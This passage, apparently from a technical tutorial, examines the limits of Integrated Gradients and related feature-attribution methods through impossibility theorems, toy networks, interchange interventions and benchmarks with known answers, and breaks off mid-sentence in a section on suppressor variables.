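Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures because each takes an infimum over networks. A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which always add up to 1.

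### The theorems and their proof

The main theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues state that for a complete and linear method, no rule does better than that:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

This needs two further assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the input with a suitable shape further away, which small ReLU networks like $f$ and $g$ can do. Second, the baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution of inputs, must not lie entirely inside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

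The proof uses two networks that have identical attributions, but near the input one rises and the other falls. A rule based only on attributions must give "rises" with the same probability $q$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$, because of the network that rises, and its specificity is at most $1 - q$, because of the network that falls, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

For one feature, $f$ and $g$ are such a pair. For many features, we take a sum of separate functions, $F(x) = F_1(x_1) + \ldots + F_n(x_n)$, for which IG gives feature $i$ the score $F_i(x_i) - F_i(x_i')$. We then reverse the slope of $F_j$ near $x_j$ and adjust $F_j$ further away so that $F_j(x_j) - F_j(x_j')$ stays the same, which leaves all $n$ scores unchanged. If the baseline is a distribution, the average of $F_j$ over that distribution replaces $F_j(x_j')$, and we can keep the scores the same by adjusting $F_j$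 where the distribution puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x_j$.

This argument needs each feature to get the credit for its own term. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and sensitivity (b) guarantee this for a function of one feature, and linearity extends the guarantee to sums of such functions. Completeness and linearity, in the sense used so far, would not be enough. With two features, a contrived method could use the slope for $x_2$ as the score of $x_2$ and assign the rest of the total to $x_1$. That method is complete and linear, yet it reveals the slope for $x_2$ exactly. IG and the Shapley value satisfy sensitivity (b), so they cannot assign credit this way.

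To find the effect of €1,000 more income, the applicant can use the same application with €1,000 more income as the baseline. The income score then equals the difference between the two outputs, but running the network on both applications gives the same number directly.

### Why handling saturation has this cost

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness rules out one possible repair to the method, which is to strengthen sensitivity (b) so that a feature scores zero whenever the function ignores it near the input. Their example is a function of two features that is 1 when $x_1$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. If the input is far enough to the right of the step, the function ignores both features near it, so the stronger condition would make both scores zero. But if the baseline is to the left of the step, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

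The function $k$ shows the same conflict in a continuous case. Its score of 1 is right for a user who wants to know how the output went from 0 to 1, but an applicant who took the score as advice would gain nothing by increasing the feature.

### What the plain gradient can tell

The plain gradient does better on the local question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds when the change is small enough. Suppose the slope at the input is $s > 0$ and changes by at most $M$ per unit of the feature. Raising the feature by $\delta$ then raises the output by at least $s\delta - \tfrac12 M\delta^2$, which is positive as long as $\delta < 2s/M$. This limit is larger when the slope is steeper or the function curves less. For $g$, the gradient of −1 implies that lowering the feature from 2 would raise the output. This holds for any decrease smaller than 1.5, and a decrease of exactly 1.5 brings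 the output back to 1.

A user cannot determine the effect of even a very small change from the IG score. The score does not depend on $\delta$, and $f$ and $g$ have the same score but opposite slopes.

Users of IG can also report the gradient at the actual input next to the IG score. This would distinguish $f$, $g$ and $k$, and it would take no extra computation because the standard algorithm already calculates that gradient.

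The impossibility theorems rely on only one bad pair of networks, and such a pair might be very rare. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a result that, for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the attribution is misleading at least a quarter of the time. Their proof implicitly assumes that the baseline has mean zero, so it does not cover a baseline that is a single positive value.

A parabola shows how easily errors of this size arise. Let $F(x) = x(2 - x)$, with a baseline of 0. The score at $x$ is also $x(2 - x)$, which is positive between 0 and 2, but raising the feature lowers the output once $x$ passes 1. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the score's sign is therefore wrong about the effect of raising the feature for a quarter of them, those between 1 and 2. A user who relied on the sign would still do better than chance on this function.

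### Trained networks

To test attributions on ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They took twenty test examples and used the attributions to infer recourse and to identify spurious features. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how sensitivity trades off against specificity as the score threshold changes. A useful method's curve lies well above the diagonal line that random guessing produces. On images, every method's curve was close to the diagonal.

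This result should worry a practitioner more than the theorems do, because nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method. But it is weak evidence that completeness caused the failures, partly because twenty examples is a small sample. A single pixel also usually has very little effect on an image classifier, so the correct answer may depend on tiny differences that any method would struggle to detect. And few people ask what would happen if one pixel were brighter. They look at a heat map to find the region that mattered, and a method that fails on single pixels could still find it.

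### How much the theorems rule out

A defender of IG can reply that the theorems concern a use IG was never meant for. Its scores account for the change from the baseline, for both $f$ and $g$. Sarpong and Commey similarly hold that attribution results in general are meaningful only relative to the mathematical assumptions that define them. On this view, the applicant was mistaken to use a comparison with the baseline as a forecast.

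That reply is correct, but people who consult an attribution often want to know what would happen if something changed. A warning that the scores are relative to a baseline doesn't tell them that a score may have the wrong sign for a small change.

The defender can also point out that the theorems concern the worst case. Any given rule fails for some network in the class, but it could still be right for 95% of the networks that people train. For a nearly linear function, IG's scores are close to the gradient times each feature's change, so their signs are usually a good guide. The theorems don't establish how often real networks resemble $g$. Still, a user who relies on the scores for a local question needs some reason beyond completeness and linearity to believe that the network is well behaved.

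### How simple a function has to be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what that other reason could be. They start from the class of functions that the user considers possible. The prediction at one input narrows this class to the functions that give the same output there. The explanation narrows it further, to those that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that was possible before the explanation.

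For linear functions, the gradient is informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole function. If we add tiny wiggles that keep each function within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear one, the predictions hardly change, but the gradient becomes uninformative because a wiggle at the input can give it almost any value. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for the class of all polynomials. It becomes informative if both the size of the gradient and how fast it can change are limited, or if the degree and coefficients of the polynomials are limited.

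This is compatible with the positive result of Bilodeau and colleagues about the gradient, which fixes the function before choosing a distance. For any one smooth function with a non-zero slope, the gradient correctly predicts the direction of change over some distance. But if the class includes functions that bend arbitrarily fast, no single distance works for all of them, so a user who doesn't know which function the network computes cannot tell how far to trust the gradient.

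Günther and colleagues write that many of their negative results carry over to any explanation derived from the raw gradient, and they list IG among the gradient's variants. IG also uses gradients at other points on the line from baseline to input, so the result for the plain gradient does not cover it directly, but their proof can be adapted. With two or more features, randomly drawn data points almost never fall on that line. We can therefore change a function inside a thin tube around the line to produce any IG scores with the required total, without changing its predictions at the sampled points.

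The paper also proves that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative when their depth is limited. The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A score can therefore describe one prediction perfectly without giving any information about another. In these rich classes, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one.

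"Uninformative" here means that the user cannot rule out any pattern of predictions with certainty. Someone who thinks wild functions are unlikely could still reasonably learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on probability to future work, and their results cover tabular data, not text or language models. They still think explanations can serve as heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, but that in high-risk settings the recipient should also get information about the function's complexity or stability. For the gradient, a guarantee that it stays stable around the input would be enough. This proposal is sensible, but users rarely have such a guarantee for a large network.

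Attributions can answer some global questions. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can discard a feature that affects the output, even when its average is exactly zero. In the paper's example, the data lie on a ring and the output clearly varies with the first feature, but the function's values off the ring cancel that feature's score at every point on the ring. The solution is to compute the scores on every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur in the data. If a feature's score is zero at all of these points, the function does not depend on that feature across these combinations. In practice, this means shuffling each column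 of the data table independently before computing the scores.

IG has a related property. If a feature's score is zero at every point on the line, not just at the input, then its derivative is zero along the whole line, apart from isolated corners. Positive and negative slopes that cancel over one distance cannot cancel over every distance. In both cases, the user gets a guarantee by computing many scores instead of one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), despite its title, deals with a different problem, the ranking of correlated features.

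### Running the network instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define what they want to know and then query the model directly. They write that once the task is concrete, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. An applicant who wants to know the effect of €1,000 more income can enter the higher income and read the new score. In the one-feature example, one extra run at 2.1 gives 1.1 for $f$, 0.9 for $g$ and 1 for $k$.

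A question about a whole range of values takes more runs. Suppose the output changes noticeably over only a tenth of a feature's range. Twenty random queries would all miss that part with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and fifty would all miss it with probability 0.5%. The user can choose the number of queries based on how much risk of error they accept, which is not possible with a single IG score.

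Querying the model about one feature takes little compute, but testing every pair of pixels in a 100 × 100 image would take about 50 million runs. For inputs of that size, gradients or IG can still help a user choose which features to test, though the user may miss a feature with a misleadingly low score.

Direct queries also require access to the network, which a rejected applicant usually lacks. If a bank sends the applicant only a list of scores, the applicant can't check them. The bank could instead report what the network's output would have been for a few specific changes, so the applicant wouldn't have to infer anything from the scores.

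## What a single score leaves out

IG can establish that a hidden unit affects the output, but its single score reveals little about what the unit represents, which a researcher also needs to know to understand the network. Probes describe the information in a representation but don't establish that the network uses it. Two small networks illustrate these limitations.

### Two networks that add

One of them is the network described earlier, from the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues. It adds $i$, $j$ and $k$, but its output does not depend on the hidden units that hold $i + j$ and $k$. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network adds $i$ and $j$ first and then adds $k$. Probes seem to confirm this, because they find the intermediate values that the hypothesis predicts.

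An interchange intervention refutes the hypothesis. If we copy the value of the $i + j$ unit from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the output should change from 6 to 12, but it stays at 6. IG also gives evidence against the hypothesis, with scores of zero for both unused units.

The other network, from Potts's 2021 talk on his work with Geiger and colleagues, adds four numbers. One hidden unit adds the first pair, another adds the second pair, and the output is the sum of the two units. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7 and the output is 14. With a baseline of zero, IG gives each unit a score of 7, and the plain gradient is 1 for both. These scores don't show that the units draw on different inputs. Potts used the input (3, 4, 6, 2), which gives IG scores of 7 and 8, but they differ only because the second pair has a larger sum.

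IG correctly gives the units equal scores, because each contributes 7 to the output. The scores don't describe how the network arrives at those contributions.

A defender of IG could go further by treating each hidden unit as an output and attributing its value to the inputs. The four inputs score 3, 4, 0 and 0 for the first unit and 0, 0, 5 and 2 for the second, which distinguishes the units. But these scores don't determine what function each unit computes. A unit that computed $(x_1 + x_2)^2 / 7$ would also have the value 7 on this input, and IG would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same scores of 3 and 4.

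Interchange interventions can distinguish these possibilities. On the input (1, 1, 6, 3), the first unit holds 2. Copying this value into the run on (3, 4, 5, 2) gives an output of 2 + 7 = 9, as expected if the unit holds the sum of the first pair. If the unit held the sum of the second pair, the copied value would be 9 and the output would be 16. If it computed the squared function, the output would be about 7.6.

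### Content and cause

The three families of method differ in what they reveal and in what the researcher has to supply.

| | Probe | IG | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the unit represents | Whether a chosen property can be read from it | Nothing directly | Whether it plays the role of a chosen variable |
| Effect on the output | Nothing | One amount | The output after each replacement |
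| Inputs covered | A dataset | One input and one baseline | Every pair of inputs tested |
| What the researcher supplies | Labels for the property | A baseline | A causal hypothesis and a location |

Probes can be unreliable even as descriptions, because a probe is a trained model and may have learned some of the information itself instead of finding it in the network, as Potts warned in the talk. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does well on those too, it is probably memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. But a selective probe can still find information that the network never uses. In the network that adds three numbers, for example, the probe only has to copy the unit's value.

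IG does not show why a unit matters, so the analyst has to guess, as Potts said in the Stanford lecture. A probe may not settle the question, because it can find a property in units with large IG scores even when the network does not use that property. Suppose two units hold $u = A + B$ and $v = A - B$, and the output is $u - v$, which equals $2B$. When $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, the units hold 4 and 2, and with a baseline of zero their IG scores are 4 and −2. A probe can read $A$ perfectly by averaging the units, but $A$ has no effect on the output, because raising it changes both units equally. The analyst can test this by replacing both units with their values on an input that has the same $B$ and a different $A$, which leaves the output unchanged.

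Before using interchange interventions, researchers must find an alignment between the network and their hypothesis to test. A variable may correspond to part of a representation or to several representations together, so Stanford AI Lab calls the set of possible alignments "astronomically large". In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this brute-force search a major limitation of existing methods. Probes and attributions can narrow the search even when they are inconclusive, because researchers can then use interventions to test the candidates they identify.

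Potts also sees no clear, direct path from IG to better models. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since some developers use attributions during training to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. But interchange interventions offer a more specific training signal. Developers can train a network to give the output that a causal model predicts after each intervention, which pushes the network towards the structure they want.

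### A model trained on quantifiers

Geiger and colleagues applied all three methods to BERT, a pretrained language model, on a natural language inference task. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Each sentence had two quantifiers, such as "every" or "no", and could also have adjectives, an adverb and a negation. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

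The researchers used the hardest version of the dataset, whose training set contains only the examples that a simple symbolic model would need. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, while a recurrent network without pretraining reached 46.3%. BERT's training also included labels for the relations between shorter phrases, and without these its accuracy fell to 54.5%. Training therefore encouraged BERT to compute the kind of intermediate result that they then looked for inside it.

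#### Interchange interventions

Their most successful hypothesis was that BERT works out the relation between the two object noun phrases and uses it to choose the label. In the premise and hypothesis about bakers, both phrases are "bread", so the relation is equivalence. To test a location, they copied its value from one example into another and checked whether BERT's new label matched the one a causal model gave after the same change of relation. They did this for every ordered pair among 1,000 examples that BERT had classified correctly.

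The best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's object adjective. There, every interchange between two examples in a set of 383 gave the predicted label. The largest such set in the recurrent network had seven examples. For the other words and phrases tested in BERT, the largest sets had between 55 and 214.

A set of 383 examples involves about 146,000 interchanges, so it is unlikely to arise by chance, but it is still only a partial success. The researchers required only one interchange in the set to call for a different label, so many of the others may have been easy cases in which the label stayed the same. The result also doesn't cover the other 617 examples. When the researchers changed the hypothesis so that the value at this location also depended on the premise's subject noun, the largest set was only slightly smaller, at 372 examples. The evidence that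 this location carries information about the object phrases is therefore better than the evidence about exactly what information it carries.

The search was also slow. Geiger and colleagues ran 154 experiments that took 1.15 hours each on average, or about 177 hours in total.

#### Probes

Probes trained on 12,800 examples to read the same relation from BERT's hidden representations found it in nearly all of the locations tested, whether measured by accuracy or selectivity. Interchange interventions succeeded in only a few locations. These findings are compatible because a network can carry information in many places but use it from only a few.

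Selectivity was uninformative for quantifiers and negation. These words form so few distinct pairs that a probe can memorise random labels for all of them, so its selectivity was near zero whatever the representation contained.

#### IG scores

To test IG, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed at exactly one position, such as "every sleepy cat meows" and "every hungry cat meows". They expected the changed position to matter most, because the premise would entail the hypothesis if the adjectives matched. They compared the score at that position with the score at a randomly chosen position where the words matched. They used scores from BERT's first layer, because in later layers the attribution concentrates at the marker at the start of the input, which BERT uses to predict the label.

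The changed positions had positive scores on average, and the scores of the two groups differed with $p < 0.00001$ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values by rank. One sentence in the appendix describes the matched positions as the positive ones, but this looks like a slip, because the figure's caption describes the changed positions that way and the main text of the published paper reports that the experiment confirmed the researchers' expectation.

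This test is fairly easy to pass. The small $p$-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure how large the difference was or how often the changed position scored higher. The researchers also knew the answer in advance and did not compare IG with the plain gradient, which might also have passed. Even a perfect result would only establish that the changed word mattered, and would not suggest that the fourth layer combines the adjectives and nouns into a relation between phrases. Geiger and colleagues call a single importance score "an impoverished characterization" of a representation's role, and their experiment supports that judgement.

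### Scores for pairs of features

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a single score combines a feature's own effect with the effects of its interactions with other features. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Some researchers have tried to make attributions more informative by scoring combinations of features.

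Integrated Hessians, which *Explaining Explanations* introduced, scores pairs by applying IG to itself. The IG score of feature $j$ is a function of the input, so we can attribute that score to the features in turn. For two different features, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

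The second derivative measures how quickly the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. There is also a score $\Gamma_{jj}$ for each feature with itself. By completeness, the scores that involve feature $j$ add up to its ordinary IG score:

$$\sum_i \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \text{IG}_j(x).$$

The sentiment example $F = x_1(2x_2 - 1)$ shows what applying IG a second time adds. Here $x_1$ is the strength of the praise and $x_2$ is 1 if the sentence affirms it. At (1, 1), IG gave the praise a score of 0, although removing it lowers the output by 1. With a baseline of zero, the IG score of the praise is $x_1 x_2 - x_1$. Applying IG to this score at (1, 1) splits it into −½ for the praise itself and ½ for its interaction with the affirmation, which cancel to give the 0.

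With only two features, we can also find the interaction by running the network four times. The output is 0 with neither feature, −1 with only the praise, 0 with only the affirmation and 1 with both. The praise alone therefore contributes −1, the affirmation alone contributes 0, and their combination contributes the remaining 2. Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends.

| | Praise alone | Affirmation alone | Interaction | Total |
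|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0 | 1 | no separate score | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | −½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Four runs | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Integrated Hessians detects the interaction but reports only half its size, and it assigns ½ to the affirmation alone, although the affirmation has no effect without the praise. The four runs also give the correct ablation effects, which Integrated Hessians doesn't provide. Removing the praise takes away both the −1 and the 2, so the output drops by 1, and removing the affirmation lowers it by 2. But running every combination of $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs, which is more than a million for 20 features.

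ReLUs cause another difficulty. In the toy network, $F = x_1 + 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. Software that evaluates the formula would therefore report no interaction at (2, 3), although neither feature can switch on the hidden unit alone. *Explaining Explanations* avoids this by smoothing the ReLUs.

The number of pairwise scores also grows with the square of the number of features. A person could look through the 190 pairs in a 20-word sentence, but even a small image has millions.

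Jumelet and Zuidema tested how well Integrated Hessians and several other methods recover real interactions. They trained small networks to recognise artificial languages without error. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols are identical. Neither symbol alone is evidence of whether the string is valid, so a good method should rank that pair above all other pairs. Some combinations of method and baseline recovered the rules, but performance varied widely.

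They then applied the methods to a large language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical, and found that success on the artificial languages might not predict success on this model. Researchers can check interaction scores thoroughly only when they already know the rules, so on a large model, a detailed table of interactions may look more convincing than a list of single scores without being more reliable.

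### Scores for groups of pixels

A group of pixels is easier to interpret than a single pixel or pair. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) builds such groups for image classifiers. A separate segmentation model first divides the image into regions. The method starts from the pixel with the highest IG score in a region, uses second derivatives to find pixels that interact strongly with it, and adds them to the group. In most experiments it forms five groups of up to 2,000 or 3,000 pixels each. It then scores a group by averaging, along the line from baseline to input, how steeply the output changes in the direction of that group's pixels, for many random subsets of the group.

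They compared the results with IG by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with estimates from the surrounding pixels and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy fell. A larger fall means a higher score on this test. On ordinary photographs, the groups' advantage over IG ranged from large (0.37 against 0.06 for one classifier) to small (0.26 against 0.23 for another). On photographs of birds, the groups beat IG by only 0.02 to 0.05.

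The segmentation model accounts for some of this. Without it, scores on the bird photographs fell for three of the four classifiers, in one case from 0.65 to 0.56. The neat outlines of the groups therefore partly reflect how the segmentation model divides an image into objects, and they are not evidence that the classifier distinguishes the same objects. Random starting pixels also gave lower scores than the ones selected with IG, so even here IG is useful for deciding where to look.

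The group scores lack some of IG's guarantees. Mehrotra and colleagues take the absolute value of each slope, so a score doesn't show whether a group raised or lowered the output. They describe completeness as only approximate. They also list linearity and non-negative scores among the method's properties, but these conflict. Linearity requires every score to change sign when the network's output changes sign, so the scores can't stay non-negative unless they are all zero.

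A group's score doesn't isolate the interaction either. In $F = x_1 + x_2$, the features don't interact, but the pair still gets a positive score because the output changes in the direction of the pair. The method uses second derivatives to find the group, but the group's score also includes whatever the pixels contribute separately. The method is also slow. For one classifier on the bird photographs, it took an average of 25 seconds with five groups and 35.6 seconds with nine.

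### Scores for features with a known meaning

Researchers can also work out what the internal features mean before scoring them. In the network that adds four numbers, interchange interventions can establish that one unit holds the sum of the first pair. The unit's IG score of 7 then means that this sum contributed 7 to the output. Concept-based methods have a similar aim for images, explaining a prediction through high-level concepts, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe as capturing crops or patches of the input.

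The choice of features can change the scores considerably. In the example with $u = A + B$ and $v = A - B$, the units had scores of 4 and −2, which did not show that $A$ was irrelevant. If we treat $A$ and $B$ as the features instead, the function is $2B$, and at $A = 3$ and $B = 1$ IG gives $A$ a score of 0 and $B$ a score of 2. The network, the input and the straight line from the baseline are the same as before, and the scores still add up to 2. The only change is that IG divides this total between more meaningful quantities.

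The researcher has to find those quantities by some other method, and IG can't detect a wrong label. If a researcher labels $B$ "politeness" when it tracks sentence length, a correctly computed score of 2 will wrongly suggest that politeness raised the output. Interchange interventions could expose the mistake, for example by copying $B$ between sentences that are equally polite but differ in length. If $B$ represented politeness, the output would not change.

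Named features also rarely account for everything in a hidden layer. Suppose a layer's vector of values is

$$h = c_1 d_1 + \ldots + c_K d_K + e,$$

where each $d_k$ is a direction with a known meaning, $c_k$ is how strongly it is present, and $e$ is whatever the named directions leave out. We can give IG the values $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ and the entries of $e$ as its features. Their scores then add up to the whole change in output, and the scores for $e$ show how much of it has no name. A researcher who drops $e$ from the report loses completeness and may not notice that most of the output came from the part nobody has interpreted.

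## Tests on classifiers where the answer is known

When an attribution for a trained network looks odd, either the method has failed or the network relies on something odd. Researchers can tell which if they set the network's weights or planted a feature it has to use, because they then know how it reaches its answers. In such tests, IG has done better than the plain gradient on some networks and worse on others.

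### Networks with hand-set weights

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph neural networks that each detect one chemical group, or motif, in a molecule. In these networks, each atom receives messages from the atoms it is bonded to. The researchers chose every weight by hand, without training, so that each layer recognises a larger piece of the motif than the layer before. They then ran each network on molecules that contained its motif and on more than five million that did not, including many that resembled the motif, and found no errors.

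The correct answer for a molecule is the set of atoms that belong to the motif, so a good attribution should score these atoms above all the others. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom outscores a randomly chosen other atom in the same molecule. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 if every atom gets the same score. A second measure, average precision, penalises wrong atoms near the top of the ranking, and its chance level here is 0.343. An atom's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its features, and both measures use only the ranking of atoms, so the test doesn't check whether the signs or amounts are correct.

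Each network comes in two versions that differ only in the last step. Let $p_v$ be the strength with which atom $v$ signals the motif, which is 0 if the motif is absent and reaches at least 1 at some atom if it is present. One version outputs the largest $p_v$. The other outputs

$$F = \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_v \text{ReLU}(1 - p_v)\Big),$$

which is 1 if any atom signals the motif and 0 if none does.

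| Method | AUROC, largest signal | AUROC, saturating | Average precision, largest signal | Average precision, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
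| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |

The last three methods are specific to graph networks and search for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction.

On the saturating version, gradient saliency ranks atoms no better than chance, while IG's ranking is almost perfect. If only one atom signals the motif, the formula reduces to $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - p)$, the saturated function from earlier sections, so every atom's gradient is zero at the actual input.

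When the network outputs the largest signal instead, the gradient doesn't vanish, and the three gradient-based methods do equally well. All three do worse on molecules that contain the motif more than once, because the gradient passes only through the copy with the strongest signal. So IG's large advantage in this benchmark comes from one design choice in the last step of the network.

### Fractions of an atom

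IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 saturating networks. It made occasional errors on the other three. Because the weights are known, Matuszek and colleagues could trace how some of these errors arose.

The worst case was a motif in which a nitrogen is bonded to three carbons. IG's ranking was perfect for 964 of the 1,137 molecules with this motif. In some molecules the nitrogen also has a fourth carbon, outside the motif. At position $\alpha$ on the line from the baseline to the input, every atom and bond is scaled to $\alpha$ times its real value. A message multiplies three of these values, so the unit that detects a nitrogen with four carbons computes $\text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$, which stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, a slight increase in any of the four carbons raises the unit's value and therefore the output, so the fourth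 carbon gets credit too. But completely removing this carbon leaves the prediction unchanged, because the network handles nitrogens with three carbons separately.

Matuszek and colleagues call the extra credit unfaithful to the model. It is wrong as an estimate of the ablation effect, which is zero. But the network does respond to the fourth carbon along the line, and IG correctly includes that response. The problem is that the line passes through inputs with 97% of a carbon atom, which no molecule has.

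They used this to build a network on which IG usually fails. The original network detects a carbon that has one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a bond to another atom. On that network, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The new version adds layers that pass signals between neighbouring atoms without changing the prediction for any real molecule. With these layers, IG's ranking was perfect for only 7.6% of molecules. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, which applies to networks that agree on every possible input. These two networks agree on real molecules but give different outputs for the fractional ones in between.

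Gradient saliency beat IG on one additional network, which detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond and uses a more conventional design. Saliency's AUROC was 0.788, against 0.708 for both IG and gradient × input. The network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, like a missing atom, so the oxygen's vector is the same in the baseline and the input, and IG gives it no credit. Saliency does credit the oxygen, but only because it sums gradients for input entries that are zero in the actual molecule, such as the entry for carbon. Matuszek and colleagues consider this success accidental.

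They warn against using the benchmark to rank methods. It can show exactly what causes an error, but because its networks are built by hand, it can't show how often the same error occurs in trained ones. The main set of motifs also excludes rings, which are common in real drugs.

### Planted words

Planting a feature in the training data leaves the mechanism less certain but allows tests on ordinary trained networks. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted special words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest case, one artificial word meant the label was 0 and another meant it was 1. In the two harder cases, the label depended on whether a second special word was also present, or on which of two special words came first. Adding the altered examples made each dataset 20% larger.

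The researchers verified that the networks had learned these shortcuts. On test texts where the planted words determined the label, every network trained with the shortcut classified at least 99.7% correctly. Networks trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

They then took as many top-ranked words as the shortcut contains and measured precision, the share of those words that were planted. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on three datasets with three shortcuts each. The table gives the mean precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

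| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (length of each word's gradient) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG, placeholder word as baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The IG figures are for logits. On BERT, the plain gradient found nearly all the planted words and IG missed many of them, while on the LSTM, IG found more of them than the gradient did. A method's results on an easy shortcut also did not always hold for harder ones. Gradient × input had perfect precision on the LSTM when the shortcut was a single word, but only 0.35 on long reviews when the label depended on a second word.

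The comparison on BERT is not quite fair to IG, because Bastings and colleagues reduced each word's vector to one number differently for the two methods. They used the length of the gradient vector but added up the signed scores for IG. When they averaged the signed entries of the gradient instead, its precision on BERT also fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. They did not test the length of the IG vector, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

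BERT's design may also explain why IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine cases. BERT standardises each word's vector before its first main layer, so multiplying the vector by a positive number $\alpha$ has almost no effect on the output. If the researchers took gradients just before this step, then $F(\alpha x) = F(x)$, and the gradient at $\alpha x$ is the gradient at $x$ divided by $\alpha$. Every IG score is then the same multiple of gradient × input, so the two methods rank words identically. In that case, each word's true gradient × input score is also zero, because rescaling its vector doesn't change the output, and the computed scores are mostly rounding error. Comparing IG's total with the change in output would have revealed the problem.

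This kind of test shows that a network uses the planted words and measures whether a method finds them. It doesn't show that the other words have no effect on the output. A network can get every label right and still give a slightly higher score to a text that contains "wonderful". Both networks are also small and old by current standards, and the reversal between them is a reason not to assume that either result carries over to newer models.

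### Altered photographs

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in an earlier test with planted features. In that test, photographs of dogs and birds had backgrounds that matched the label, and the test's designers assumed that the network used the background. But a network trained on the same data could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so an attribution that highlighted the animal might have been right.

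To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each photograph a random label, and altered only the photographs with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network could beat chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%.

For these 70 networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region where alterations could occur. None of the five methods did this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP that averages gradients as IG does but uses many baselines. It put 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image on average. The plain gradient was among the other four, but the study didn't include IG.

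The methods detected the presence of a watermark more often than its absence, although its absence is just as good a reason to choose the other label. They also did not reliably give the alteration more attribution as a network became more accurate and depended more on it.

The 69% may understate how well SHAP did. The measure adds up absolute values over the whole image, so tiny scores on tens of thousands of other pixels can amount to a large share of the total. Some of those scores may be correct, since the pixels can move the output slightly without changing the label. A user looking at the heat map might still spot the watermark. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before relying on a method to find unknown flaws, developers train a network that has to use a known feature and check whether the method highlights it.

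### Suppressor variables

In the planted-feature tests, the features that the network uses also predict the label. But a network can also use a suppressor variable, which has no association with the target and yet improves predictions when the network combines it with other variables.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case. Let $z$ be the target, either 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be noise that is independent of it. The model receives two measurements:

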